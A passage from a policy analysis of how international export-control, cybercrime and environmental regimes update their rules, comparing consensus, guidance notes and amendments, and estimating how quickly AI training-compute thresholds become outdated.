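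The other members could not remove Russia, because that decision would also need consensus. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports on a think-tank analysis of a "Wassenaar minus one" coalition, in which like-minded states would coordinate without Russia. In practice, they had already started to do so. The arrangement expressly lets members adopt further national measures, and during 2024 France, Britain, Canada and the United States were among those that introduced very similar controls on the blocked technologies.

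The control on quantum computers shows how closely these governments worked together. Several adopted the same thresholds, which depend on a machine's error rate and its number of working qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs an export licence only if its error rate is 0.01 per cent or less, while one with 2,000 or more needs a licence at any error rate. The governments did not publish their reasons for starting at 34 qubits. The United States waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave others an incentive to copy the text.

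The EU had a legal difficulty because it had always based its common list on what the regimes agreed. France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists instead, which could differ within the single market. Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets the European Commission update the common list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission had suggested using this power for blocked items (Akin, *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, 2025). On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted additional commitments, also as members of the arrangement (European Commission, 2025).

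The Commission then added the blocked items as a new "500 series" of entries, including 4A506 for quantum computers. These entries have been in force since 15 November 2025. The Commission's reading is defensible, since Article 17(1) refers to what the member states have accepted and does not explicitly require every other member of a regime to agree. A critic could still object that the arrangement never adopted these commitments, and that Cyprus is not a member of it. Officials here used an existing power in a new way because the ordinary way of updating the list had failed.

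Russia has not stopped all updates. At the plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also deleted entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. These changes were useful, but the statement does not mention quantum computers or chip-making equipment. In late November 2026, the website's *Control Lists* page still gave the 2025 lists as current, and the next plenary was due in Vienna that December.

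The EU has kept adding to its own list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the Commission's September 2026 update combined the regimes' 2025 decisions with further commitments by member states. The update covered more chip-making equipment and some advanced computing chips. It was to be published and take effect after the Council and the European Parliament had scrutinised it for two months.

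The parallel controls limit the damage from the veto, but states that do not adopt them can sell the same items without breaking any shared rule, and exporters have to follow several lists. Governments also spent more than two years finding a way around the blockage. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that states increasingly create new controls alone or through other groups, though nobody has made a serious effort to dismantle the regimes.

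### The Australia Group

The Australia Group has the same decision rule as Wassenaar but does not include Russia, which makes it a useful comparison. The group first met in 1985, after Iraq used imported chemicals to make weapons. Its members are now 42 countries and the EU, and most of them are also in Wassenaar. They agree on lists of chemicals, germs, toxins and production equipment, and each member decides for itself which exports to license.

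The Australia Group has kept updating its lists while Wassenaar has been blocked. It updated them in June 2024, as Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024) reports, and again at its Paris plenary in June 2026. The chair's statement from that plenary (Australia Group, 2026) also criticises Russia in terms that no body with a Russian veto could have adopted. Participants discussed artificial intelligence too, but the statement mentions only that it has benefits and risks.

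Consensus can therefore work among more than 40 participants if they broadly agree on who and what they are worried about. The blockage in Wassenaar seems to arise because a member with a veto is in open conflict with most of the others and is itself a target of their export controls. Russia's membership alone does not explain it, since Russia had belonged from the start and the members still agreed on substantial changes in most years until 2022. Russia also belongs to the missile and nuclear groups, which both updated their lists in 2024, according to a *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

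The two groups control different things, which limits the comparison. Chemical and biological weapons are illegal, and many of the listed chemicals and germs have limited commercial value. Wassenaar's members decide on controls for lasers, chips and computers, which large industries depend on. Even without Russia, they would probably find it harder to agree than the Australia Group does.

### States that have no vote

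Leaving a hostile state out makes consensus easier, but the lists also affect countries that had no part in writing them. Some of those countries see the regimes as a club of rich states protecting their technological lead. They can point to the biological and chemical weapons treaties, which both promise cooperation in peaceful uses of science. Iran and others have long argued that the Australia Group's controls on exports to other parties to these treaties are hard to reconcile with that promise.

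China has taken the complaint to the United Nations. In early December 2026 the General Assembly adopted, for the fourth time, a Chinese resolution on peaceful uses of technology. It calls for a stronger UN role and urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations (Yicai, *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持*, 2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the vote showed that abusing export controls and building a technological "iron curtain" were unpopular (万 and 曹, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, Xinhua, 2026). China's own use of export controls weakens its case somewhat. In November 2025 it imposed new licensing requirements on certain precursor chemicals bound for the United States, Mexico and Canada.

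The regimes reply that nobody has to follow their lists and that many outsiders choose to. The head of Wassenaar's secretariat called the lists "a public good" that any country may use, and said the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*). Albania and Montenegro formally committed to the Australia Group's rules in 2025 without joining it. The regimes can also argue that states have a sovereign right to decide what they export, and that clear common lists make trade easier because companies know which goods need a licence.

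This works well for a small country that wants a ready-made list. It does less for a country whose companies cannot buy the listed goods, because that country can read the list but has no say in it. At Wassenaar's technical briefing in 2025, for example, non-members learned about changes that members had already made. States that meet the criteria can in principle join, but every existing member must agree, and no state has joined since India in 2017.

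The members have a practical reason to care about this criticism, since their own criteria include whether buyers could get an item from a non-member. If China makes a comparable chip or AI model and does not apply the same control, refusing a licence may simply send the customer to a Chinese supplier.

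## The case for requiring formal consent to every real change

Countries outside the export control regimes object to rules that others wrote without them. A state that has joined a treaty can have a similar complaint if a committee later gives the text a meaning that the state's parliament never considered. Opponents of informal updating therefore want every real change to go through an amendment or a protocol, which each state can refuse.

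The case for formal consent starts with ratification. In most democracies, a government has to take an important treaty to parliament, which debates the text, may insist on reservations and passes any laws the treaty requires. If officials later agree that the text covers more than parliament was told, parliament gets no second vote. Several governments made this point at the Vienna Conference in 1968. The objection applies even when the new reading is good policy, because it still creates a duty that parliament never approved.

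Critics can also point to who sits on these committees. The prosecutors and police on the T-CY have an interest in broadly defined offences and strong investigative powers. A parliament would also hear from defence lawyers, companies and people who worry about their privacy.

### Knowing in advance what is a crime

The objection is strongest in criminal law. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbid courts to convict people of acts that were not crimes at the time. The statute of the International Criminal Court also requires judges to read definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy.

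A treaty committee publishes a guidance note years after the treaty, and few people outside government will ever read it. Many national statutes copy the treaty's wording, so a judge who is unsure what that wording covers may consult the note, even though the note does not itself create a crime. A defendant could then go to prison because of an interpretation that officials agreed on in a closed meeting.

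Human rights law does leave some room for old offences to cover new cases. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of two British men convicted of rape and attempted rape of their wives, although English law had long exempted husbands. The Court found no violation of Article 7. It reasoned that judges may clarify an offence gradually, as long as the result is consistent with the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it.

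This test separates the easy cases from the hard ones fairly well. Someone who breaks into a phone can foresee that a court will treat the phone as a computer, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model could not easily foresee that a court would treat the model as a device designed primarily for hacking.

### The whaling judgment

The 1946 whaling convention set up the International Whaling Commission, in which every party has one member. The Commission can amend the convention's Schedule, which contains the limits on whaling, by three-quarters of the votes cast. An amendment binds every party that does not object to it. The Commission can also make non-binding recommendations by a simple majority.

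In 1982 the Commission amended the Schedule to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero. Japan objected, but withdrew its objection in 1986. The following season it began killing whales in the Antarctic under Article VIII, which lets a government issue permits "for purposes of scientific research".

Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. It argued that Article VIII allows researchers to kill whales only when no other method is available, and that the Commission's resolutions proved the parties had agreed on this. The court's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Judgment)* rejected the argument in 2014. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they could not count as a subsequent agreement between the parties or as practice that established one. The resolutions that did have consensus only asked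 governments to consider whether they could do the research without killing whales, and did not prohibit killing whenever another method existed.

Judge Christopher Greenwood counted 40 resolutions that Australia had cited (*Separate opinion of Judge Greenwood*, 2014). The Commission had adopted ten by consensus, the last of them in 1994, and 30 by majority vote, including one by 24 votes to 20. In his view, such votes showed that the parties did not agree.

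Greenwood's second argument matters more for the design of treaties. The Commission could already adapt the convention to new circumstances by amendment, and the negotiators had safeguarded that process by requiring a large majority and letting states opt out. If recommendations could have a similar effect, states that lacked the votes for an amendment could get the same change "through the back door". He therefore saw less need to interpret this as a treaty whose meaning changes over time.

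The same reasoning counts against the 2021 vote on aerosols under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but less strongly, because a single state can block an amendment to that treaty's main text. The whaling commission, by contrast, can act against a minority's wishes. Greenwood's argument is most persuasive where states can realistically use the formal procedure.

Japan lost the case anyway. The judges found by twelve votes to four that its permits did not fall within Article VIII, according to a court press release (Scoop, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, 2014). The Commission's guidance played a small part. The Court held that the parties have a duty to cooperate with the Commission and should give due regard to recommendations to assess non-lethal methods. The International Court of Justice's official summary, *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), gives the resolutions and guidelines as one of three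 reasons why Japan's research plan should have analysed whether such methods were feasible. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied this. So a government that is free to reject a recommendation may still have to show that it considered it.

### A pesticide and the US courts

The American case was about decisions the parties had adopted by consensus. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, so the ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The parties then decided how much each country could have for those uses. They also set conditions, including that countries should allow new production only if existing stocks were not enough.

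The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to carry this out for 2005. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the agency had allowed more new production than the parties' decisions permitted because it had not properly accounted for American stockpiles.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the EPA. Congress had told the EPA to follow the Montreal Protocol, but the court held that decisions the treaty's parties made after ratification were not part of the law Congress had enacted. If they were, Congress would have let an international meeting write rules that bind Americans, which would raise serious constitutional doubts. The court avoided that problem by treating the decisions as political commitments. Other governments could press the United States to honour them, but a private group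 could not enforce them in an American court.

This ruling is a bigger problem for supporters of quick updates than the whaling judgment is. No party had dissented, and the Senate had approved a treaty that expressly let the parties decide on critical uses, yet the parties' decisions had no direct force in American courts.

However, the ruling concerns American law and did not release the United States from whatever it owed the other parties. The parties' decisions also went far beyond ordinary interpretation, because nobody could derive a tonnage from the word "critical". Judges may be more receptive when the parties have agreed on what an existing term means, as the US Supreme Court was when it considered how other countries had understood "bodily injury" in the air-transport convention.

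### Police access to data in other countries

The Budapest Convention is an example of a committee taking the consent objection seriously. Police often need evidence from a server in another country. They normally ask that country's authorities to collect it, but this process, called mutual legal assistance, is often too slow for data that someone can move or delete in seconds.

Article 32 of the convention gives police two shortcuts. They may look at publicly available data wherever it is stored, and they may obtain data stored in another party's territory if a person with lawful authority to disclose it consents. The drafters discussed going further but could not agree, so they listed only the situations that everyone accepted. According to the convention's Explanatory Report, the article neither authorises nor precludes other situations.

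As people moved their e-mail and files to cloud services, those other situations became common. In November 2011 the T-CY set up a group to study the problem, and in December 2012 it adopted the group's findings. The group found that police needed access across borders, and that some states were already going beyond what the convention provided for. It also warned of risks to suspects' rights, third parties, personal data and police operations. According to the Council of Europe's *Transborder access to data and jurisdiction* (2014), the group proposed that parties make better use of existing cooperation rules, that the T-CY issue a Guidance Note on Article 32, and that the parties negotiate a protocol.

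In June 2013 the committee decided to start work on a protocol in 2014, but it suspended the plan in December 2013. News reports about mass surveillance by intelligence agencies had made governments wary of any new police power. The European Union's data protection authorities argued that a protocol would violate EU law if it let police abroad apply their own country's rules to data held in Europe. In February 2014 a committee of the European Parliament opposed any protocol "or guidance intended to broaden the scope" of Article 32. Many of these critics objected to wider access itself, so requiring each state's formal consent would not have satisfied them.

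In the Guidance Note it adopted in December 2014, the T-CY mostly read the article narrowly, though it could have stretched it to fit cloud storage. The Council of Europe's *Transborder access to data (Article 32)* (2014) explains that a suspect must consent freely, without force or deception by the police. Accepting a website's terms of service may not count as explicit consent. Service providers are unlikely to be able to consent for their customers, because they normally hold the data without owning or controlling it. Police must also know that the data is in another party's territory. If they arrest a suspected drug dealer whose mailbox is open on his phone, and he agrees to let them read it, they may do so only if they are sure of the data's location.

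The committee repeated that other situations are "neither authorised nor precluded". If police do not know where the data is, each state has to judge for itself whether a search is legitimate, in light of its own law, international law and its relations with other countries. The committee was being honest, since the drafters had deliberately left the question open and the parties still disagreed about it. But police got no common rule for one of the cases where they most needed one.

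At the same meeting, the committee adopted its group's conclusion that a protocol on transborder access was necessary but not feasible at the time. The group expected more countries to act alone, with unclear safeguards, and this was already happening. That April, a US court had held that a warrant could reach e-mails an American company stored abroad. In 2018 Congress settled the matter for the United States by passing the CLOUD Act, also without the consent of foreign parliaments. The Act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they keep it.

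### The Second Additional Protocol

The parties later returned to the formal route. The Council of Europe's governments adopted the Second Additional Protocol in November 2021, and it opened for signature on 12 May 2022. The protocol lets police ask a service provider in another country directly for subscriber information, such as the name behind an account, and ask domain name registrars who registered a website. It also provides for quick cooperation in emergencies and joint investigations, and contains detailed rules on protecting personal data.

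Supporters of formal consent are clearly right that a Guidance Note could not have created these arrangements. They allow officials in one country to send requests directly to companies in another, and some governments have to change their laws before companies may answer. The safeguards are also more detailed than anything a committee could plausibly find in the convention's original text.

The drawback has been a long wait. Fifty-two states had signed the protocol by November 2025, but only four had ratified it by the latest count in the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. Hungary became the third in February 2026 and Costa Rica the fourth in April. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force (Global Security Mag, 2022), so it was still one short more than four and a half years after it opened for signature.

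Signing has already had some effect, with between 30 and 40 countries reforming their laws in line with the protocol, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. A country can let its companies answer foreign requests without waiting for the treaty, but it cannot rely on the protocol to make other countries do the same. The protocol also leaves open the hardest question from 2012, searches that extend to computers abroad. The negotiators discussed the subject but left it for later work.

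### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The newest cybercrime treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, is at an even earlier stage. Russia first proposed it, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 states had signed it by early December 2026 but only three had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The United States has not signed it. Russia planned to submit it to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

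The signatories have not even agreed on rules of procedure for their future conference, and a session in January 2026 ended without consensus. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that governments were divided mainly over Rules 16 and 17, which cover how far groups outside government may take part. Some proposals would restrict when these groups can speak and whether anyone may refer to the situation in a particular country.

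Governments are nevertheless preparing to add to the treaty. They are due to meet in January 2027 to discuss a protocol, and a Russian foreign ministry official quoted by the news agency RAPSI described the meeting as the start of negotiations. The convention must have at least 60 parties before its conference can consider adopting a protocol, so any text could wait for years.

The proposals for the protocol are a good argument for formal consent. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. It also suggests that companies could be liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services if they should have known that criminals were using those services. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content and the criminal use of AI, and adds a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts that cause substantial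 harm through computer systems. A government that regards these as threats to free speech can refuse to join the protocol and still belong to the convention. It would have much less protection if a majority on a committee could interpret the existing text to cover the same crimes.

Other governments doubt that a protocol is needed. The European Union wants evidence of a gap first, and Britain would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other treaties already cover the problem. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new obligations. Anjum and Abdalla add that the convention's wording is technology-neutral and can already apply to crimes that people commit with AI. Supporters of guidance make the same argument about the Budapest Convention.

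### The reply from those who defend guidance

Defenders of guidance argue that a parliament that ratifies a ban on breaking into any "computer system" has accepted a general rule, and must expect people to apply it to machines that do not exist yet. Applying the rule to a phone therefore carries out the parliament's decision. If each new device needed a protocol, states would spend years agreeing on things that none of them disputes, and criminals in countries that had not ratified it would benefit.

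They also point out that without an agreed reading, a prosecutor or judge in each country still has to interpret the treaty alone, and the results may conflict. After 2014, countries that lacked a common rule on data abroad wrote their own, which supports this argument. A published note at least lets defendants, companies and parliaments see how governments understand the text, and object if they disagree.

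The T-CY's unanimity rule for notes answers part of the consent objection, because Australia's resolutions failed for lack of unanimous support. The rule does not help a parliament that disagrees with its own government's delegate. National courts can protect that parliament, as American judges did in 2006, but the same note may then carry weight in one country and none in another.

The two sides agree on more than their general statements suggest. The table applies their arguments to changes that treaty bodies have made or considered.

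| Change | Supporters of formal consent | Defenders of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A new device plainly fits an old definition, like the smartphone | Accept guidance | Accept guidance |
| Criminals use a new technique for an existing crime, like a botnet | Accept guidance if each act already fits an offence | Accept guidance |
| A committee spells out the limits of an existing police power, as in the Article 32 note | Accept guidance if it adds no power | Accept guidance |
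| A majority settles a disputed term over objections, as in the 2021 aerosol decision | Require an amendment, or at least the agreement of every party | Many would accept it, especially if one state can block an amendment |
| The parties set quantities under a power in the treaty, as with methyl bromide | Accept it between governments, but want parliament to approve any effect in national law | Accept it if the treaty gives the parties that power |
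| Police get a new power to act across borders | Require a protocol | Mostly accept that it needs a protocol |
| A new crime, such as spreading false information with AI | Require a protocol and a national law | Accept that it needs both |

Both sides could use the negotiating record to sort many of the harder cases. If the drafters never thought of something, like a smartphone, an agreed reading can apply their rule to it without contradicting anything they decided. If they discussed a question and recorded that they could not agree, as with data stored abroad, a committee that answers it is making a bargain that the states declined to make. The record will not always help, because negotiators sometimes choose a vague phrase that each hopes to interpret in its own way later, and they seldom write that down.

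## How fast each method updates and how fast AI rules go out of date

Defenders of formal consent accept that protocols take years. Eight cases, two from each regime, show that the other methods have often been slow too.

| Problem | Method | Recognised | Decided | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election interference by computer | Guidance note | November 2018 | July 2019 | On adoption | 7 months |
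| Police access to data abroad | Protocol | November 2011 | November 2021 | Not yet | 15 years so far |
| Novichok agents | Simplified amendment | March 2018 | November 2019 | June 2020 | 27 months |
| Aerosols that act on the nervous system | Interpretation by vote | 2008 | December 2021 | On adoption | 13 years |
| Use of biological weapons | Review conference understanding | 1996 | 1996 | On adoption | Under a year |
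| Regular review of biological science | New advisory body | 2006 | Not yet | Not yet | 20 years so far |
| Intrusion-software controls that hindered security research | List revision | March 2016 | December 2017 | March 2022 (United States) | 6 years |
| Quantum computers | Addition to the Wassenaar list | By 2024 | Not yet | Not yet | Over 2 years so far |

A problem counts as recognised from when a government or treaty body first publicly treated it as something for the regime to solve. The Novichok row starts a little earlier, with the Salisbury attack, which HSToday describes as the first use of such an agent. Counting instead from the first listing proposal would shorten the delay by seven months, while counting from the early 1990s, when the Novichok programme became public, would lengthen it to more than 27 years.

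The table also simplifies the dates of effect. Canada had co-sponsored the Novichok change, yet it took effect for Canada on 5 February 2021, eight months after the date in the table, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling*.

A count like this misses blocked proposals unless someone deliberately includes them. The five finished updates in the table have a median delay of 27 months. Adding the three unfinished ones raises the median to more than four years, and it can only go up while they remain unfinished. Eight hand-picked cases are not a fair sample, but a larger count would have the same bias toward finished updates. The bias would probably be worst for export controls, because the members keep their failed proposals secret.

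The method used does not predict the delay very well. Agreements on how to interpret existing treaty text took from a few months to 13 years, depending mainly on whether governments disagreed.

### Why a compute threshold loses its meaning

Whether such delays are too long depends on how quickly an AI rule goes out of date. This is easiest to work out for a compute threshold.

Regulators use training computation as a rough guide to what a model can do. Suppose negotiators find that models trained with 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, have some dangerous ability, and they attach duties to every model at or above that figure. As training methods and data improve, developers can produce the same ability with less computation, so the rule misses some new models that have it. The rule still covers the largest models, because their developers keep spending more on training.

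If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years a developer needs only

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

where C₀ is the original threshold. The table applies this to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

| Time between reviews | Needed if r = 3 | Needed if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ (3 times less) | 10²⁴ (10 times less) |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ (9 times less) | 10²³ (100 times less) |
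| 5 years | 4.1 × 10²² (243 times less) | 10²⁰ (100,000 times less) |

An Nvidia H100 chip, at its full theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need more than 300 years to do 10²⁵ operations. It would need about 16 months to do the five-year figure at r = 3, and little more than a day at r = 10. If parties reviewed a threshold only every five years, it could therefore cover a handful of companies at first but miss work that a small firm could do by the time of the next review.

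Hardware also gets cheaper, which makes the remaining computation easier to buy and to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that this improvement is about 1.3 times a year and that *r* is about 3. If *r* is 3, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The paper concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more computation over time, or a large share of it from the start.

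### Estimates of r

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and most later estimates are higher. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, collected the later estimates in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They include estimates from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, from Scher, and from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

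| Estimate | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's own guess, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide because there is little good data. In the direct method, researchers group models of similar ability, find the first one whose training computation they know, and look for later models that needed less. Each group contains only a few models, so one odd pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. If that drop repeated every month, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Other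 researchers fit a formula that links ability, computation and date, but their answer depends on the formula they choose. Ho concedes that one of his papers wrongly assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given date, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

The estimate also depends on how researchers combine the results. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a weighted average of about 60, which would halve the computation needed every two months. Ho lists the median of Scher's estimates as only 16. A rate of 60 cannot hold for long, since five years of it would reduce 10²⁵ operations to about 13 seconds' work for one chip. Ho doubts even his own figure of 10, because it implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart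 and do not look that different.

Other evidence suggests lower rates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the threshold in the example, and left out everything that companies do after the first stage of training.

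Progress may also depend more on the size of training runs than on the passage of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large models more than small ones. These were the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold each year, so the benefit of both changes kept growing too, which looked like a steady stream of inventions.

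If this is right, *r* is not a constant, and a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would go out of date more slowly. The effect might be modest. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had stayed at 10²⁵ operations, the efficiency gain might have been a factor of 2.5.

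For a treaty, the most relevant rate is how quickly other developers can match an existing ability. Some do this by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Researchers measuring scientific progress often exclude distilled models, since much of their ability comes from the larger model. But a regulator should include them, because the small model falls below the threshold whether or not it was distilled.

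AI may now be raising *r*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain this. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study did not measure *r*, but if training methods started to improve twice as fast, *r* would be squared, so an *r* of 3 would become 9.

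A reasonable planning range is therefore about 3 to 10, though the true figure could well be lower or higher. These figures describe general ability on standard tests, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly.

### Comparing the two speeds

At these rates, a threshold would need a new number every seven and a half months if r = 3, and every three and a half months if r = 10, to stay within a factor of two of its intended level. The Wassenaar limit on fast computers, which has the best record in any of the four regimes, needed to double only about every two and a half years.

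No method in the first table reliably meets that standard. The note on election interference took seven months, but guidance cannot change a numerical threshold. An unopposed change to the chemical schedules takes about a year, as does a revision of the Wassenaar list, and by then the threshold would be three to ten times too high. After 27 months, as long as the Novichok listing took, it would be about 12 times too high at the slower rate and nearly 180 times too high at the faster one. Negotiators could allow for the delay by setting the first threshold that much lower, but this would burden developers whose models do not yet have the ability in question.

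### Why falling loss is not the same as r

In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of measurements that seem to show progress more directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use pretraining loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a better model has a lower loss.

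Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted a line to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

It does not follow that *r* has risen sevenfold. A developer can lower the loss just by using more computation, with no better method at all, whereas *r* compares the amounts of computation that give the same result. To get from one to the other, one needs to know *b*, the fall in loss that ten times more computation would bring with unchanged methods, and *g*, the factor by which the developer's computation grows each year. If *d* is the yearly fall in loss and *b* stays roughly constant, then

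r = 10^(d/b) / g

The loss curve gives only *d*, so the estimate of *r* depends on the value assumed for *b*. If *d* is the recent fall of 0.156 and computation grows fourfold each year, *r* would be about 9 with a *b* of 0.1 but only 1.5 with a *b* of 0.2.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Comparing companies is even harder, because the result depends on how each one divides text into pieces and on the test data,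 which for OpenAI was its own code.

Even so, a limit on loss would have the advantage that, unlike a compute threshold, it would still apply to a company that found a way to reach the same loss with less computation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Pachocki's idea as a set of common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that a company would not cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and could look for better training methods while they waited. The limit would then go out of date too, because models with the same loss would become more and more capable.

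### Wording without a number

Supporters of broad wording can fairly say that this problem comes from putting a number in the treaty. A ban on using AI to develop a nerve agent, or a duty to test any model that could seriously help someone make one, would mean the same thing whether training the model took 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁰. The biological weapons treaty has no number to revise, and its ban has covered new methods for half a century.

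The duty to test shows the limit of this argument, because someone still has to decide whether a given model is covered. The cybercrime committee's note on computer systems extends to tablets "or similar", which works because anyone can see what a tablet does. Nobody can tell from a model's description whether it would give a weapon-maker serious help. To find out, testers need access to the model and enough time, and the model may do much better once someone gives it suitable tools or trains it further.

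Testers can also differ on which models are the most capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch AI's general and mathematics indexes but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A rule for "the most capable models" would have covered different models depending on the skill measured.

These decisions would also take time. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 in about a year, so a committee that needed seven months for each ruling would often rule on a model the company had already replaced. A developer can apply a compute threshold without waiting for anyone, by counting operations before training starts. This is the main reason to accept a threshold that goes out of date.

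## Who can block an update

An outdated compute threshold is tolerable only if the parties can replace it, which depends on how many of them must agree. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia has been able to block important changes on its own. Environmental and shipping treaties have tried approval rules that the security regimes mostly avoid, and there are now decades of results from some of them.

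| Rule | Whom a change binds | When it takes effect | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Every party | On the date the parties choose | Any one party |
| Qualified majority that binds everyone | Every party, including those that voted against | After a notice period, such as six months | A minority large enough to defeat the vote |
| Tacit acceptance with a right to opt out | Every party that does not object | After a deadline for objections, often a year or more | A minority large enough to defeat the vote, or enough objectors afterwards |
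| Majority that binds only those who agree | The parties that ratify | Once enough parties have ratified | A minority large enough to defeat the vote, or enough parties that do not ratify |

A rule that binds only the parties that accept it respects consent best, but it can be extremely slow to take effect. In September 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention adopted an amendment banning rich countries from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones. It took effect in December 2019, and only 104 of the 191 parties had accepted it by 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). The parties can change the convention's lists of wastes more quickly, because a change binds every party that does not opt out. They adopted controls on plastic waste this way in May 2019, and the controls applied from January 2021. The export ban was a bigger step, but that hardly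 explains why it took over 22 years longer to take effect.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of certain ozone-damaging chemicals each country may produce and consume. Its parties can tighten those limits without ratification, through what the treaty calls an adjustment. Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lays down the procedure:

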